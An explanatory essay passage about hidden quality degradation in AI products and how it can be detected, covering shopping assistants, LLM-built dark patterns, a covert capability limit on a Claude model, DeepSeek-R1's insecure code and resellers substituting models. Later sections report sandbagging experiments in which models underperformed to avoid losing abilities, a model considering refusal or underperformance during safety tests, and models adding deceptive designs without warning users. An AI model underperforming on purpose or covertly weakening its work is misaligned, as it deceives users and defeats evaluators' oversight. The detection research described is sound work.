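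People with an AI assistant spent more than those who used search. The difference was largest when the assistant had steering instructions, at over one euro on average. The products people bought had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups. Assistant users spent more even though they trusted the assistant less than search users trusted search and found the task harder. Zac and Gal say that the participants did not notice the manipulation.

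The two standard assistants raised spending even though nobody had told them to. Zac and Gal attribute much of the increase to the products the assistants showed. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the assistants favored well-known brands, which often cost more. An assistant could therefore steer people towards more expensive products simply because its training data contains more about famous brands.

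Each person in the experiment made one cheap purchase, and customer ratings are a crude measure of a shirt's quality. The experiment also did not test product degradation, because the cheap shirts stayed as good as before and shoppers could ignore the assistant and still buy one at the same price. Someone whose phone has been deliberately slowed cannot avoid the loss of quality by ignoring a recommendation.

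*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) used a simulation to study steering aimed at AI agents that shop for people. A platform and six sellers learned by trial and error which actions earned them the most. The platform ranked the products and awarded badges such as "Best Seller". The sellers could write more persuasive descriptions and pay for a higher position.

The shopping agent itself was a formula and not a working language model. It gave each product a score of

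α × quality − β × price + bias,

where α and β set how much the agent cares about quality and price. The bias adds points for a high position, a badge or a persuasive description. Each extra point multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 2.7. Affonso based the size of these biases on earlier tests of real models. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77 percent of the time.

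Consumers' average gain, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1 percent when the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit the agent, and by 27.0 percent when only the platform did. It rose by 9.6 percent when only the sellers did. In that case, the sellers with the best products could afford the most persuasion and the platform still ranked products by quality, so the persuasion mostly helped good products.

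The combined harm was more than twice 17.4 percent, the sum of the separate effects. Once the platform let sellers buy the top positions, a seller with a poor product could buy one and use persuasion where it worked best. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent. The platform and sellers did not need to communicate or to understand why their tactics worked.

The platform had one tactic that resembles a damaged good, which was to display a *decoy*, an unattractive option that makes another product look better by comparison. Decoys alone had almost no effect on consumers in this simulation, but that result depends on how strong Affonso assumed the agent's bias to be, so it is weak evidence about how real shopping agents would respond. The sellers also could not change the quality of their products, so they could not have learned to degrade them.

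### Shops with manipulative designs

A *deceptive design*, also called a dark pattern, is an interface that tricks or pressures people into choices that benefit the company. A typical example is a countdown clock on an offer that never ends. Some also make the product work worse, such as by letting people start a subscription with one click but requiring a phone call to cancel it.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) ran the first study of whether language models add such designs without an explicit request. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, they asked only 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Some built a product catalogue and then asked ChatGPT, in two rounds of changes, to make customers more likely to choose the shop's own shoe, "The Schu". Others built a checkout page and asked for more newsletter sign-ups. Both groups used plain business language and did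 not ask for manipulation.

All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive pattern, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Some had countdown timers and invented customer reviews. ChatGPT never warned participants about the patterns it had added, and only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the designs. But every participant had asked for more sales or sign-ups, so it is hard to tell how much that request contributed.

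Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Deception at Scale*, the largest and most recent measurement so far. They had four models create 1,080 parts of shop pages, including search boxes, shopping carts and membership forms. Some instructions gave no priority, some listed business goals such as maximizing sales, and others listed usability principles. Designers then examined every result and the model's explanation of it.

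When the instructions stated no priority, 52.5 percent of the designs contained at least one deceptive pattern. Prioritizing business goals raised this share to 68.3 percent. When the instructions prioritized usability principles, the share was 46.7 percent, which is close enough to 52.5 percent that the difference could be due to chance. The type of design mattered more than the instructions. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive pattern, compared with about 6 percent of search boxes.

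These percentages depend on a broad definition of deception. The most common pattern was using color to influence people, for example a red button that a model said would "create urgency or excitement". Many shoppers would see nothing wrong with a red button. The next most common was missing information, usually a form that collected personal details without explaining how the shop would use them.

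The most relevant category is *obstruction*, which means making something needlessly difficult. The designers found only 37 cases of it among roughly 1,060 deceptive patterns, including shopping carts that didn't let customers remove an item and sign-in windows that couldn't be closed. A "remove" button takes almost no effort to add, so these shops were worse than they needed to be.

Even these cases may have been oversights, because the models wrote simple pages without the scripts that normally make a shop interactive, and a button is easy to forget in a page that does not have to work. Business goals did not make obstruction much more common either. When asked for more sales, the models added 210 more deceptive patterns in total, but 206 of these involved visual manipulation, hidden information, or emotional and social pressure rather than making the shop harder to use.

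Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce deceptive designs by changing the instructions. In a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, 54.2 percent of the designs were deceptive when the instructions stated no priority. This fell to 48.6 percent when the instructions said to avoid deception, and to 38.9 percent when they listed twelve human values, including privacy, autonomy and informed consent. Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these differences could be due to chance.

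The four models in the main test date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may produce better or worse designs. A more serious limit is that none of the models had data on how shoppers responded. An agent that could test its pages on real customers might find that a missing button raises sales, even if it would never otherwise have removed one.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given an AI agent control of a real product's quality and scored the agent on how many people upgraded. The counterfeit sellers controlled quality but gained by lying about it. The assistants steered shoppers towards more expensive products but could not lower the quality of the cheap ones.

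Such an experiment could be based on the invented chat service from earlier. An agent would run free and paid versions of a service and could set the speed of each, along with many other features. Every speed would have to cost the same to provide. Otherwise, the agent might slow the free version just to save money. The agent's score would be the number of upgrades, and its instructions would not mention speed.

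A second group of agents would run the same service, except that its speed would not affect how often free users upgraded. If only the first group slowed the free version, the agents would be doing so because of the effect on upgrades. The researchers could then check whether the agents told users about the delay, and whether a sentence forbidding them to harm free users stopped the slowdown as easily as a sentence about fraud stopped the inflated coffee trades.

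Simulated users would make this experiment cheap and harmless, but the researchers would have to decide in advance how much people dislike waiting, so any finding that delays increase subscriptions would follow from their own assumption. With real users, the agent would have to discover that effect itself. Companies with large free services are best placed to run the experiment with real users, and Pandora has published its advertising experiments, which suggests that at least some of these companies might share the results.

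## When an AI assistant's own answers are made worse

The agents in those experiments sold coffee, repairs and shoes, while an AI assistant's product is its own answers. Many of those answers are credence goods. A programmer whose assistant writes working code rarely knows whether the same model could have written something faster or safer, because they would need a second answer from the model at full capability to find out.

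In 2026, users accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of weakening their assistants. In one case, Anthropic had announced a hidden limit. In the others, the companies had mostly been trying to save time or computing power. In an older case, involving the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, nobody has shown that anyone made its answers worse on purpose.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind, and that users would not see this happening. Such requests included designing AI chips and building the systems that spread a model's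 training across many machines.

Anthropic named three ways it could intervene. It could modify the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It could use steering vectors, which change the model's behavior by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of new or existing weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and leaves the rest unchanged. A model can still write fluent, plausible answers under any of these interventions, so a user would have trouble noticing them.

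Anthropic treated other sensitive subjects openly. A classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests) sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This kind of substitution is called a *fallback*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit only in the system card. Fable cost twice as much as Opus, and a customer who got a weakened answer would presumably still have paid the Fable price.

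Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on those organizations might still have been large. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of them, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to about 30 percent of those organizations' requests. The true share would probably have been lower, because AI developers are heavy users.

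### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. First, it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Second, its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban.

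Anthropic explained the secrecy only afterwards, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so a company must take time to make it robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

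The argument for hiding the safeguard makes technical sense. Someone trying to get past a visible safeguard can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. With a hidden one, they would have to judge whether each answer was slightly worse than it should have been. But the same argument applies to requests about dangerous biology, where Anthropic had done the extra work to make the safeguard visible. Hiding the safeguard let Anthropic launch earlier, and it could have delayed the launch instead.

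### What the critics said

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the objections came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed models and from AI safety experts who normally agree with the company.

Anthropic may have been right that there would be very few false positives, but nobody outside the company could have checked. A researcher who gets a visible fallback by mistake can complain, reword the request or use another model. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, the researcher has no reason to do any of these, and Anthropic loses complaints that would have helped it correct the classifier.

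A weakened answer can also spoil the research that depends on it. Suppose a university team is testing whether a new method makes training cheaper, and Fable writes slightly inefficient code for the test. The test shows no saving, so the team drops a method that works. If Fable had openly refused, the team would have lost an afternoon but would not have been misled about its method. Research on AI safety faces the same risk, because much of it involves training and modifying language models.

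Many critics also suspected a commercial motive. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model openly, but thought this safeguard was mainly meant to protect its competitive position. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for other subjects. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research. Goldman reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

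The limit's design gives the suspicion some support, because it applied to a type of work however careful the developer was. A rival with excellent safeguards would have received the same weakened answers as one with none. Still, Anthropic could hardly have inspected every customer's safeguards. And if a company believes it is more careful than its rivals, it will see the same policy as serving both safety and its own interests, so outsiders will find it very difficult to separate its motives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, takes the sensible middle position that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its models to build frontier models, even if those reasons were partly competitive, but made a serious mistake in how it first went about it.

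### The reversal

Anthropic gave way within about two days, apologizing that "We made the wrong tradeoff" and promising to make the limit visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised 11 June, describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model handled it. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

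A visible fallback still lowers quality, but a user who sees the notice can take the work elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Anthropic says Fable scores slightly lower than Mythos on some tests because of fallbacks.

The original limit clearly fell short of counterfactual quality, because the full-strength model already existed and weakening it took extra work. It is less clear that Anthropic was steering anyone. Its main aim was apparently to slow certain projects, and weaker answers would have done that even if no user had changed their choices. By the test used for Dupuit's carriages, this was covert degradation for a purpose other than steering. The secrecy would still have influenced some choices, because a researcher who knew that an answer was weakened would probably have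 tried a rival's model.

Anthropic disclosed the policy only in general terms, so Fable's users, unlike buyers of IBM's slow printer, could find out why some answers would be worse, but not which ones. Anthropic stood to gain by keeping more of its lead. If it was right about the dangers of faster AI development, the public would have benefited a little too. Researchers would have lost out by paying full price for weaker help.

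### Claude Code in the spring

Anthropic had faced complaints about hidden degradation in March and April, when many users of Claude Code, its programming tool, said the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, which affected different users at different times.

| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
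|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and less use of customers' allowances | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Scores fell by 3 percent in one evaluation |

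Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually produces better answers but takes longer and uses more computing power. Some users waited so long at the high setting that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less capable and much faster at medium effort on most tasks.

Anthropic therefore deliberately accepted somewhat weaker answers, but this was an ordinary engineering trade-off. The same users got quicker replies, and their allowances lasted longer. Better answers would also have cost Anthropic more to provide. The company explained the change in a message inside the program, and anyone could switch back. Most people kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it more prominent. They may have been happy with it, or they may have ignored the notices and stayed with the default, as people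 often do.

The second change did more obvious damage. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit. A bug in the change made it lose track of those reasons as it worked, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also forced Anthropic's servers to reprocess text they would normally have kept ready for reuse, which Anthropic believes is why some customers ran out of their allowances sooner than expected. Nobody seems to have benefited, and because the bug made each request more expensive to process, it is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to save money by quietly weakening the product.

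The third change was meant to save words, and Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any harm. It found the 3 percent drop only when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. A drop of that size is easy to miss in daily use. If it meant three more failures per hundred tasks, someone who gave the tool 20 tasks a day would see about three extra failures in a working week.

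This is mostly Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check all of it, but it is detailed and often unflattering. The company admits that the bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test, and that finding the cause took more than a week. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, although the models themselves did not cause them.

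Anthropic also wrote in its account, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Even at the time, this was true only in the narrow sense that the models themselves were unchanged, since Anthropic had knowingly chosen a less capable default. It may not have thought of that trade-off as degradation. Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a limit intended to make the model less effective.

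### GPT-5.6 Sol in July

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), and soon faced similar complaints. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, said the company had lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol without telling them.

The complaints had some basis. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort. His explanation does not show how many people the experiments affected or how much worse their answers were, and an experiment may raise the effort for some users while lowering it for others.

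OpenAI had also reduced the amount of text Sol could process at once by about 27 percent, from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When a programming session exceeds the limit, Codex replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may omit a detail the user needs later. OpenAI made the cut because the larger limit was using up subscribers' allowances faster than intended. It planned to restore the larger limit, but in early August some subscribers were still asking for it, or at least for the option to choose it and use up their allowances faster.

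Other changes in July were clearly good for users. Sottiaux said technical improvements had given them roughly 10 percent more usage. On 12 July Willison (2026) quoted Sottiaux's announcement that OpenAI was temporarily removing a five-hour usage limit and making Sol "more efficient across the board". Users could not tell from that phrase whether Sol would do the same reasoning with less computing power or just reason less.

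On the available evidence, this looks like an attempt to manage costs and allowances. Longer reasoning and a larger limit both use more computing power, so offering both would have cost OpenAI more. There is no evidence that it reduced reasoning effort in order to make people buy something else. However, it disclosed the experiments poorly, because subscribers learned about them only when the company explained that it had reversed them. Some users gained larger allowances, while others lost reliability on long, difficult tasks.

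A flat monthly fee gives any AI company a reason to skimp on reasoning, because a subscriber pays the same however long the model reasons. Charging per token creates the opposite incentive, because the company earns more when the model reasons for longer than it needs to. Both incentives differ from the damaged-good motive, which is to push customers towards a more expensive plan.

In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026), OpenAI announced a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much thought goes into each response. Free users got a different default model, with a button for harder questions. A visible control lets users choose a reduction in thought that could otherwise be hidden from them, provided that the company does not quietly change what each setting means.

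### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt included subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even if they were irrelevant to the task. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 sets of added words and ran each combination five times. Without any of these words, 19 percent of the model's answers contained a vulnerability. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did.

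Some of that increase may be due to the control system in the prompt rather than the mention of Tibet. In September 2025 the Washington Post described earlier CrowdStrike tests in which 22.8 percent of DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems was flawed when the prompt named no group. If the two sets of tests are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only four or five percentage points. With 121 sets of words, a few would also look unusually bad by chance.

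In the September tests, the figure reached 42.1 percent when the prompt said the control system was for Islamic State. The effect is much larger but is weaker evidence of Chinese political influence, since developers everywhere train their models not to help terrorists. The result raises the possibility that a model trained to refuse certain people will sometimes do careless work for them when it doesn't refuse.

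DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, about 45 percent of the time. CrowdStrike had run the downloadable model itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals. Sometimes the model planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. These refusals are visible to the user, unlike a security hole in code that appears to work.

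CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. This is plausible, because China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But poor training data could produce a similar pattern. If most programs that mention Tibet in the training data are amateur work, the model may have learned to imitate them. An irrelevant phrase in the prompt might also be enough to make the code worse.

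Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing Tibet with equally obscure regions that have no political significance. If the code became just as insecure, politics would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also test a model trained on similar data but without the political training. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat CrowdStrike's tests on exactly the same model. Outsiders cannot do that with the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic released on 9 June.

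DeepSeek-R1 could evidently write safer code at about the same cost, and it did not warn users when it failed to. The case for deliberate steering is otherwise weak. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek lowered the code's quality to influence what people chose, and it is hard to see who would gain from a flawed control system in Tibet except someone planning to attack it. Without better evidence of intent, the most reasonable view is that this was a fault in the model, possibly caused by its political training.

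### Do models lower quality for reasons of their own?

A model might do worse work because of its own preferences. In the system card for Fable and Mythos, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low. But a researcher at a rival company could find such a model indistinguishable from Fable with the hidden limit switched on.

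*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, and researchers have induced it in tests. In 2024 the safety organization Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with documents indicating that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got more answers wrong than when a high score had no such consequence. The arithmetic was equally difficult in both cases, so a lack of ability does not explain the gap. The experiment shows that models can sandbag, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers had given them an explicit reason to fail.

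When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for dangerous knowledge of biology, it ran some of the tests on a version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, to see the model's full ability. On a small fraction of the harmful or potentially harmful tasks, this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming, which is milder than actually doing so. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions about the model's abilities.

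The most likely explanation is that some reluctance to cause harm remained after Anthropic removed the safeguards. Many people would welcome that reluctance in a public model, but it makes a safety test less reliable. If the model did give a worse answer because of how someone might use it, the answer would count as deliberately poor under the reasons-based account of intention. It would have little in common with a damaged good, since the lower quality would serve to prevent harm and the model would have no other product to sell.

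While Anthropic was developing the hidden limit that would make Mythos 5's work worse, it showed the model internal documents about the plan. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and behavior that looked like distress, but the released version did not increase such behavior. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden limit, though it still had some objections.

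A model's stated preferences are weak evidence of how it would act. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against its internal states rather than take them at face value. Stronger evidence would be a drop in quality on ordinary tasks, linked to a consequence that nobody had pointed out to the model.

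## How hidden degradation can be detected

Someone who suspects hidden degradation has to show that quality fell and why. Outsiders can often show the decline with patience and a small budget, but establishing the reason usually depends on the company's own records. Public benchmark scores were enough to reveal that Apple's older phones had slowed down, yet even an inspection of the company's internal documents left its motive in dispute.

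### Paired tests

In a *paired test*, the tester sends the same request twice and changes one thing. For example, the tester might give an assistant the same programming tasks from a free account and from a paid account that promises the same model. The tester could instead change the customer's apparent identity or add an irrelevant phrase, as CrowdStrike did by mentioning Tibet. The two requests should go out at about the same time and in random order, because a busy server can make either response worse.

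Pairing also makes a real difference easier to detect with the same number of tasks. Suppose the paid account solves 125 of 200 tasks and the free account solves 105. If each account had a separate set of 200 tasks, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Now suppose both accounts had the same 200 tasks and got the same result on 150 of them. Of the other 50, the paid account alone solved 35 and the free account alone solved 15. Luck alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.7% of the time.

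Wehe, an app that David Choffnes of Northeastern University developed with two students, used paired tests to catch mobile carriers slowing down video. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works. The app replays recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube between the user's phone and the researchers' server. It also replays the same traffic with every 1 changed to a 0 and every 0 to a 1. The sizes and timing of the data stay the same, but the carrier's equipment can no longer recognize the video. If the recognizable version is consistently slower, the carrier is probably treating it differently because of its content.

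A weak signal can also slow one replay but not the other. Wehe therefore reports a difference only if the average speeds are at least 10 percent apart, the gap is statistically significant, and a second pair of replays gives the same result. Li and colleagues pooled more than a million tests from about 126,000 users and found that 30 internet providers in seven countries selectively slowed traffic.

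According to Northeastern University, AT&T slowed 70 percent of Netflix tests and 74 percent of YouTube tests but did not slow Amazon's video service when the traffic was encrypted. AT&T denied slowing services because of their content. Sprint denied the findings about its network, although the researchers had also seen the slowing on a Sprint phone in their laboratory.

Carriers sometimes said they slowed video to control congestion. Choffnes would expect such slowing only in rare busy periods, but the tests found it at all hours, which weakens the congestion explanation. A carrier that always limits video may still save money by building less capacity. It may also want customers to upgrade, since some carriers sold sharper video with their more expensive plans. Wehe couldn't test this because phones don't share the owner's data plan with apps.

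A paired test can detect only differences between the two things it compares. *WeHe*, a guide from M-Lab, which hosts the test, notes that the app will miss a carrier that slows all traffic equally. Similarly, comparing free and paid accounts would not reveal degradation if an AI company had weakened both equally. It can also be difficult to identify who is responsible. Li and colleagues found that video apps often chose a low resolution themselves, sometimes lower than the carrier's limit required.

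### Is the service running the model it names?

Many companies sell access to AI models that somebody else developed. These providers can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by secretly substituting a smaller one. If the developer has published the weights, a tester can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the provider's.

The difficulty is that a language model gives different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a color. The genuine model replies "blue" 80 percent of the time and "red" 20 percent, while the provider's service gives each reply half the time. Two answers from the genuine model match 68 percent of the time. Two answers from the service match 50 percent of the time, and so do one answer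 from each. The distance between the two sources is

0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

The distance between two sources is zero if they give the same answers equally often. Gao and colleagues applied this idea to longer passages by counting the positions at which two passages had the same token. Small samples differ by chance, so the test also calculates how large a distance to expect if both sets of answers came from the same model.

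In trials with ten completions for each of 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. The differences came from quantizing the model or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from the published model's, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that might cause this. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Liang, had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say that nobody shared the results with any of the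 companies before publication.

Different answers are not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A difference found by a test like this is therefore good evidence that a provider changed something, but the tester has to measure quality separately.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest provider could escape detection. Asking a model for its name was easy to defeat, because a hidden instruction usually made other models call themselves LLaMA. Software trained to recognize each model's writing style could not distinguish a quantized model from the original better than chance. Gao's test was more successful, but only when the provider substituted the model consistently. When 20 percent of the responses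 came from a quantized model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would mistakenly flag an honest one.

Some of these substitutions matter very little to customers. One large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent after quantization. A provider that hides the quantization is still misleading customers about what they bought.

Honest providers also make detection harder, because they run the same model in different ways. They choose how random its answers are, discourage repeated words and add default instructions, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these choices, which shift all the answers together. A provider that swaps in another model for one request in ten instead produces mostly normal answers and a few odd ones.

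The test gives each answer a score:

(how surprising the answer is − how surprising answers usually are) / the usual spread.

"Surprising" means improbable under the genuine model. The test first adjusts for any shift shared by the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. After the researchers adjusted Gao's test to tolerate the same honest differences, it detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they tried it on.

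The new test still has a serious gap. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests. When another company served the same release, the test detected the substitution 69 percent of the time with 200 requests.

These methods need either the model's weights or a service that the tester trusts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own service as the trusted one to check resellers of closed models. The tester repeatedly asks the reseller's model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, then compares how often it picks each option with results from the developer's service. This can reveal a substitution because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit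 takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. For some models, however, a small change in settings caused a false alarm.

Resellers seem to need checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested 24 model connections, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. A version of Google's Gemini answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that the resellers meant to deceive anyone, which seems right because a reseller may not know what its supplier is running.

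### Watching one service over time

Nobody outside Anthropic has an independent copy of Claude, so a customer who thinks the model has got worse can only compare it with its own past performance. The customer can give it the same kinds of programming task each day and count how many it solves, but detecting a modest decline this way takes a large number of tasks.

Suppose the pass rate falls from p to q. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, using the usual standard that luck should cause a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, a tester needs roughly

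n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

tasks before the change and the same number after it.

| Fall in pass rate | Tasks needed in each period | Time needed per period at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 58% to 38% | 95 | 2 days |
| 58% to 50% | 600 | 12 days |
| 58% to 55% | 4,300 | 12 weeks |
| 58% to 57% | 38,000 | 2 years |

A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day would therefore detect a fall from 58 to 50 percent only about one time in eight if it compared one day with the next. Using the same tasks in both periods helps, as in paired tests. If the results changed on a quarter of the tasks, about 300 tasks would be enough to detect the fall. Running them would still take six days, and a company could undo the change before the tracker finished.

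Cheaper methods check only whether the model has changed, so its quality has to be tested separately. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking a service this way costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

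Hourly testing requires a much stricter standard of evidence than the usual 5 percent level, which would produce more than 200 false alarms a day across 189 services. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, and none at OpenAI.

The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial, since the text changed while the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Such an alarm is most useful as a signal to start a larger quality test.

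Only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. The tester looks for prompts to which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied, and sends them at a very low *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 1, an increase of 0.01 in one word's internal score would change a 50–50 tie to about 50.25–49.75. At a temperature of 0.01, the same increase would change it to about 73–27, which is easy to see after a few dozen requests.

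Better monitoring would have been useful in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that these faults went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak.

### Rare targets

Anthropic expected its hidden limit on Fable 5 to affect only 0.03 percent of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have had a 74 percent chance of never triggering it (0.9997^1,000 ≈ 0.74). The tester would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of triggering the limit at least once, and would then have to spot a slightly weak answer among them.

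Tests therefore have to target the requests that a company is likely to weaken. If the limit had affected 30 percent of requests about training advanced AI models, a test of ten such requests would have had only a 3 percent chance of missing it. The tester would still need answers to compare, and could get them by disguising the purpose of some requests, as Wehe disguises video. For example, the tester could ask for software that spreads a large calculation across thousands of chips, describing it as AI training in half the requests and as weather forecasting in the rest. If only the AI version contained inefficient code, the stated purpose would be the likely cause.

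This works only if the tester guesses the target correctly. It would also fail if the company's classifier recognized the engineering under any name, because both versions would then be equally poor.

### Products that recognize a test

A product can also perform well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads in the United States. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too.

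The road tests showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The engine software used clues such as steering wheel position to recognize a laboratory test, and fully controlled emissions only during the test. Moritz Contag and colleagues later found the code that did this in copies of the software.

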